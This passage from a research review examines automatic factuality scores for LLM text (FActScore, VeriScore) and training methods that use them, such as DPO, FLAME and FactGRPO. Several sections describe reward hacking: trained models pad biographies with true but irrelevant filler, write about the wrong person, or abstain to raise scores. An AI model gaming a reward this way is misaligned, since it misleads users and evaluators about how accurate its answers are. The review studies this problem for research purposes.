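| Reason | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the fact | 43.3 | The text dates Glover Teixeira's US citizenship to 2023 and Wikipedia to 2020 |
| Wikipedia doesn't mention it | 23.3 | Julia Faye's appearance in the film *Cleopatra* |
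| The statement is subjective | 16.7 | Praise of Chadwick Boseman, copied from a journalist |
| The annotator made a mistake | 10.0 | Zamfir Arbore's work for *Românul*, which only the newspaper's own page mentions |
| The statement is irrelevant | 3.3 | A remark that little information about Arbore exists |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 3.3 | The number of awards a director won for the film *Kick* |

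Fewer than half of the 30 facts in the sample contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. A claim's absence from Wikipedia can still be good evidence that it is wrong, since an actor's page would normally mention a notable film. Absence is weaker evidence against another claim in the sample, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. These shares are rough because the sample is small.

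Min and colleagues also searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. They found support for only three, including that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. This suggests that Wikipedia's gaps had little effect on the 2023 scores.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They used VeriScore to compare a Llama model with five versions retrained to be more accurate. They checked the claims in the models' biographies against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. The original model's precision fell from 35.1% with web search to 14.0% with Wikipedia, and the drop was about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers.

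The ranking also changed. Two of the retrained models scored slightly below the untrained one with web search but above it with Wikipedia. Only one of the gains with Wikipedia was statistically significant.

The two studies are not directly comparable because Min and colleagues' annotators could read Wikipedia themselves, while Amatya and colleagues' judge was given only passages that a keyword search selected from 25-word stretches of the article. The judge may have marked some claims "unsupported" because the search missed the right passage. Two human annotators checked a sample of the Wikipedia verdicts, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 78% of the "unsupported" ones.

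Scores also depend on the language of the source. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) applied FActScore to Wikipedia's own summaries, using English Wikipedia as the source. English summaries typically scored 90–100%, and summaries in other languages scored much lower. The lower scores may reflect details that English Wikipedia omits rather than errors. A model that answers correctly in French could lose points for the same reason.

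Scores also depend on which language's Wikipedia is used for checking, because many non-English articles are shorter than the English ones. *Multi-FAct* (2024) found that longer non-English articles were more useful for estimating FActScore. Low scores for a language may therefore partly reflect the length of its Wikipedia articles.

### Which claims count

Unlike the 2023 human study, VeriScore credits filler claims, which are supported but don't address the prompt. For example, when asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of the retrained models in Amatya and colleagues' study wrote about garden designers in general, and VeriScore counted "Garden designers design and plan gardens" as a supported claim. In another biography, it twice credited the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, because one copy had "an" instead of "a".

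When Amatya and colleagues used a filter to stop giving credit for filler claims, precision for models that wrote long answers fell by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general factual questions. These drops are probably overestimates, because the filter seems to reject many relevant claims. Where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

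The extraction step is also unstable. Two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims in fewer than half of cases. Average scores can vary much less, since some differences cancel out. In a separate test with SAFE, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts changed its F1@100 by 1.5 points, which is still enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

Scores can depend far more on how researchers treat responses without any verifiable claims. Precision is undefined for these responses because the formula would divide by zero, and Amatya and colleagues counted it as zero. One of the retrained models usually answered in a single word, which often left nothing to check. Its precision on general questions was 10.1% when the researchers counted responses without claims as zero and 78.1% when they excluded them.

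VeriScore's F1@K also depends on which other models are in the study, because K is a median taken across the pool of models. For biographies, K ranged from 5 to 29 depending on the pool. Over this range, the untrained model's F1@K fell from 44.2 to 33.1, although its responses had not changed. The ranking hardly changed. However, adding one more run to the pool raised K from 20 to 23, which was enough to make the only significant improvement on biographies by a model that wrote long answers no longer significant.

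Even the same set of prompts can change between studies. Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026, and the same model's score differed by about 19 points between that version and the 2024 one.

### How well do the scores agree with people?

The choice of judge can change a score by almost 30 points. In Lage and Ostermann's test of open models, ChatGPT's biographies scored 49.7% with Qwen as the judge, 56.7% with Llama 3.1, 60.0% with Gemma and 78.4% with Olmo, compared with 58.3% from human annotators. Olmo was almost as good as Gemma at splitting text into facts, so a model that does this well can still be poor at judging whether the facts are true.

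A good judge can still come close to human verdicts. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two team members labelled 300 claims using the same kind of search results that VeriScore used, without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time, so much of the remaining disagreement may come from the claims themselves. Both annotators thought 24 of the 300 were not claims at all.

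VeriScore's mistakes were mostly rejections of claims that had support. Where both annotators agreed, 97% of the claims it accepted were correctly judged, but only 65% of those it rejected were. It accepted an average of 12 claims in each of the untrained model's biographies and rejected about 16. At those error rates, five or six of the rejected claims would have support. This estimate is rough because the sample included answers to general questions and was deliberately balanced across types of verdict, but it suggests that VeriScore's precision figures are too low when filler claims count.

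For biographies, automatic scores also track human ones fairly closely. In Liu and colleagues' test, the correlations for TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The scores were off by an average of 8 to 10 points per biography, which matters more for a single text than for an average over many.

The method also works without OpenAI's models. Lage and Ostermann's open set-up gave scores 8 to 25 points lower than the original ChatGPT estimator, but it ranked all ten systems in the same order. These systems were relatively easy to rank because their original scores ranged from 17% to 73%, and newer models with similar scores would be harder to rank.

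## Does training on these scores make models more factual?

Once a program can score a biography for a few cents, developers can use it to train models as well as test them. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the program scores them without anyone checking facts by hand, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The main danger is reward hacking, where the model raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose, such as padding a biography with trivia.

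### Training on pairs of answers

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used FActScore in this way to train two small Llama models. Llama-1 wrote ten short biographies of each person, and the researchers scored each one with FActScore. They then compared the biographies in all 45 possible pairs, marking the one with the higher score as preferred and dropping ties. Suppose a model writes a second biography of Marta Vell, the invented cellist, with nine of its ten facts supported. It scores 0.9 and the first scores 0.625, so the second is preferred even though it still contains a mistake.

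The model then learns from these preference pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives the response $y$ to a prompt, and $p_0(y)$ the probability that it gave before DPO. The change for that response is

$$g(y) = \log p(y) - \log p_0(y)$$

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, training lowers the loss

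$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

Tian and colleagues used 296 well-known people for training and 59 others for testing. They also wrote six questions about each of 200 medical conditions and kept 50 of the conditions for testing. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per Llama-2 response, as measured by FActScore. For medical questions, correct facts counted only if they were also relevant.

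| Llama-2 7B | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | % correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5 |
| Standard chat model | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6 |
| Trained on FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3 |
| Trained on model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4 |

The standard chat model is a general assistant, so the fairer comparison is with the same model before DPO. DPO raised the accuracy of the model's biographies by 19 percentage points and also increased the number of correct facts in them, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

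The method in the last row of the table doesn't need Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama-1 answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. This works because models tend to give varying answers when they are guessing. Training on these scores improved accuracy less than training on FActScore did, but the method could be useful for subjects without a good reference text.

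A model trained and tested on the same metric may score well only because it has learned to exploit the metric's mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check answers from Llama-1 against Wikipedia.

| Llama-1 7B | Checked by | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | people | 58.2 | 84.6 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9 | 92.1 |
| Medical questions | people | 66.2 | 83.8 |
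| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4 | 80.6 |

People found a large improvement on both tasks, which is good evidence that the gain was real. On biographies, FActScore measured almost the same gain as people did, but its scores were about eight points higher. On medical questions, its scores were lower than theirs, and it overstated the gain by nearly ten points. The training also changed the models' writing style. GPT-4 judged the trained Llama-1 less conversational in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

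Other researchers later applied the method and got smaller gains. FActScore rose from 37.9% to 41.6% in one test with Llama-2 and from 30.3% to 38.0% in another with Llama 3.1. Both tests used the 183 names from the first FActScore study, which deliberately included obscure people. The second test used a model trained on questions that did not ask for biographies. This kind of training can make a model more likely to state facts it has already learned, which probably helps less when it has learned little about the person.

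### Choosing what the model learns from

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on more accurate texts can make it less accurate. They gave Llama-2 access to a search system, which raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model using these biographies as the preferred answers and the ones it wrote without search as the rejected answers. Without search, the resulting model scored only 23.5% and made about 35 errors per biography. Lin and colleagues suggest that the training encouraged the model to state things it didn't know. Training avoids this problem when the model writes both the preferred and rejected answers without search.

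Training only for accuracy had another side effect, which was that a GPT-4 judge preferred the resulting 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model's answers to those of a conventionally trained version just 40.8% of the time. FLAME, the researchers' full method, addresses this by first separating prompts that need a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. The researchers build factuality pairs only from the first kind and mix them with ordinary pairs that reward following instructions. FLAME's biographies scored 47.9%, compared with 42.3% for the conventionally trained version, and the judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time.

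FactAlign, the method of Huang and Chen, scores responses with SAFE's F1@100 instead of precision alone. A response counts as a good example if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as one only if all its claims have support. The training algorithm learns from these separate labels and doesn't need paired examples. After three rounds of training, each with newly written answers, the F1@100 of Google's Gemma 2B rose from 61.7 to 86.5.

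Most of that gain came from longer answers. Gemma's answers grew from 67 claims to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. At those rates, the number of unsupported claims per answer also rose, from about 15 to 28. Precision improved more for Llama 3 8B, from 71.9% to 78.5%.

Preference pairs have another weakness, which the second biography of Marta Vell illustrates. DPO makes the whole preferred text more likely, including its mistake, and the whole rejected text less likely, including its correct sentences. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels every sentence as correct or incorrect, and its loss counts only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

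This training raised the share of correct sentences in Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 49.2% to 77.5%, as judged by the program that labelled the training sentences. On the same questions, FActScore rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%, though the two percentages are based on different units. Gu and colleagues take the rise in both as a sign that the model had not seriously exploited the labelling program, but part of the larger gain may still reflect that program's quirks.

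On biographies, Mask-DPO's FActScore was 39.4%, only slightly above the 38.0% for Tian and colleagues' method on the same model. Its biographies contained about 12 supported facts each, compared with 16 for the older method and 17 for the untrained model. Training raised precision only because it halved the number of unsupported facts.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

In most of these methods, the researchers score a fixed set of answers before training begins. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, score new answers throughout training, so the examples reflect the model as it changes. They needed a faster checker because VeriScore took about two minutes per response. They ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to less than five seconds. For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and training makes those with above-average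 rewards more likely.

The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \, \mathbb{I}[y \text{ is better than } y_{\text{ref}}]$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the number of all claims. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the response to $y_{\text{ref}}$, the answer of a reference model. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

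The third term is there because of answers like one about the lawyer Leon Wildes. The model wrote that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said it had no further details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore would rate such an answer as both precise and detailed.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the untrained model's.

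| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Training with the reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had inflated both precision and detail with general statements that were true but less relevant.

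Their main model therefore uses precision and relevance, with $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$. The 0.1 weight on relevance discourages padding but doesn't rule it out. An answer that addresses the question, has 18 supported claims out of 20 and wins the comparison gets a reward of 18/21 + 0.1, or about 0.96. An answer with 40 true but irrelevant claims that loses the comparison gets 40/41, or about 0.98.

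Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results because of the cost. They used VeriScore for both training and testing, but ran it with different language models for each, which reduces the risk that the gains reflect one model's scoring mistakes.

### An independent test

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods: FLAME, FactAlign, Chen and colleagues' method (which they call FactGRPO), KnowRL and FAITH. The rewards in KnowRL and FAITH were designed for short questions with known answers. The team first followed each method's original set-up as closely as they could, but did not fully reproduce any of the published results.

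In a replication by Amatya and colleagues, FLAME's biographies again scored higher than those of the conventionally trained version, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. A GPT-4 judge rated FLAME's answers better only 37.7% of the time, so the replication did not support the claim that FLAME improved accuracy without reducing helpfulness. However, Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased scoring models and use a newer judge.

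The released FactAlign version of Llama 3 scored 2.7 points higher than the original model on F1@100. When Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma themselves, its score fell by 2.6 points. They had left out the general-purpose training data, and Huang and Chen had also found no gain without it.

For a fairer comparison, Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results with VeriScore.

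| Method | Biographies: precision (%) | Supported claims | General questions: precision (%) | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.1 | 12.0 | 61.8 | 19.9 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 10.6 | 62.1 | 18.2 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 11.7 | 59.8 | 18.1 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 11.3 | 58.2 | 20.8 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 10.1 | 62.4 | 17.6 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

Before filler claims were removed, no method produced a statistically significant improvement in precision on either task. With them removed, FactGRPO gained 1.7 points of F1@20 on biographies, which was significant but far smaller than the published improvement. FAITH's precision on biographies also became significantly higher than the untrained model's, but its answers contained almost nothing to check.

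### How the rewards went wrong

Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with their number. When a version of the model trained without the relevance term was asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it wrote about the Shaolin Temple instead and scored 0.84 on the factual part of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. Adding the relevance term made no measurable difference in such a short training run.

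However, the other methods that wrote long answers produced filler at least as often, so these figures don't show that training caused it. The untrained model averaged about 1.4 filler claims per biography, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO. The reproduction shows that the reward encourages filler, but Chen and colleagues' own comparison of rewards is stronger evidence that models learn to exploit this.

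FAITH's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to three. They were already that short after the first stage of training, in which the model imitated short answers to quiz-style questions. The reward can credit an incomplete answer, but it only took effect after that stage, so it probably wasn't the main cause.

KnowRL gives a clearer example of a badly designed incentive. It awards 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for abstaining. If the model is right with probability $p$, an attempt scores $3p - 1$ on average, so abstaining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. On a set of 500 short questions, the released KnowRL model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its abstention rate rose from 10% to 93% and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

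### How strong is the evidence?

The reproduction has important limits. Amatya and colleagues trained only small sets of added parameters, called adapters, and left the rest of the 8-billion-parameter model unchanged. They ran each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and acknowledge that this run cannot settle how well the full method would work. FLAME's central idea is that a model should learn from its own answers, but in the shared comparison they trained it partly on answers from an older, larger Llama model. They did not retest Tian and colleagues' method or Mask-DPO.

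A separate test suggests that the results depend on the model. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a VeriScore reward like Chen and colleagues' as a baseline for their own method. Average VeriScore F1 across five prompt sets rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, but fell slightly for the two smaller Qwen3 models. The Llama result makes it more likely that FactGRPO failed in the reproduction at least partly because the training run was short.

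Luo and colleagues got better results by using VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. They then trained the model to predict these labels and to base its final answer on the reliable steps. This raised Llama's score to 71.8 and Qwen3 14B's to 73.1, though both the training labels and the final scores again came from VeriScore.

The studies give fairly good evidence that training on FActScore can make a small model's answers more accurate on the kind of task it trained for. Human checkers confirmed this for biographies of well-known people and for medical questions. There is much weaker evidence that such training improves accuracy across many subjects without making answers less useful. That evidence is mostly automatic scores reported by the methods' developers, and the one independent comparison found almost no benefit but used too little training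 to rule one out. Longer training runs, with people checking both the accuracy and the relevance of the answers, would test this most directly.
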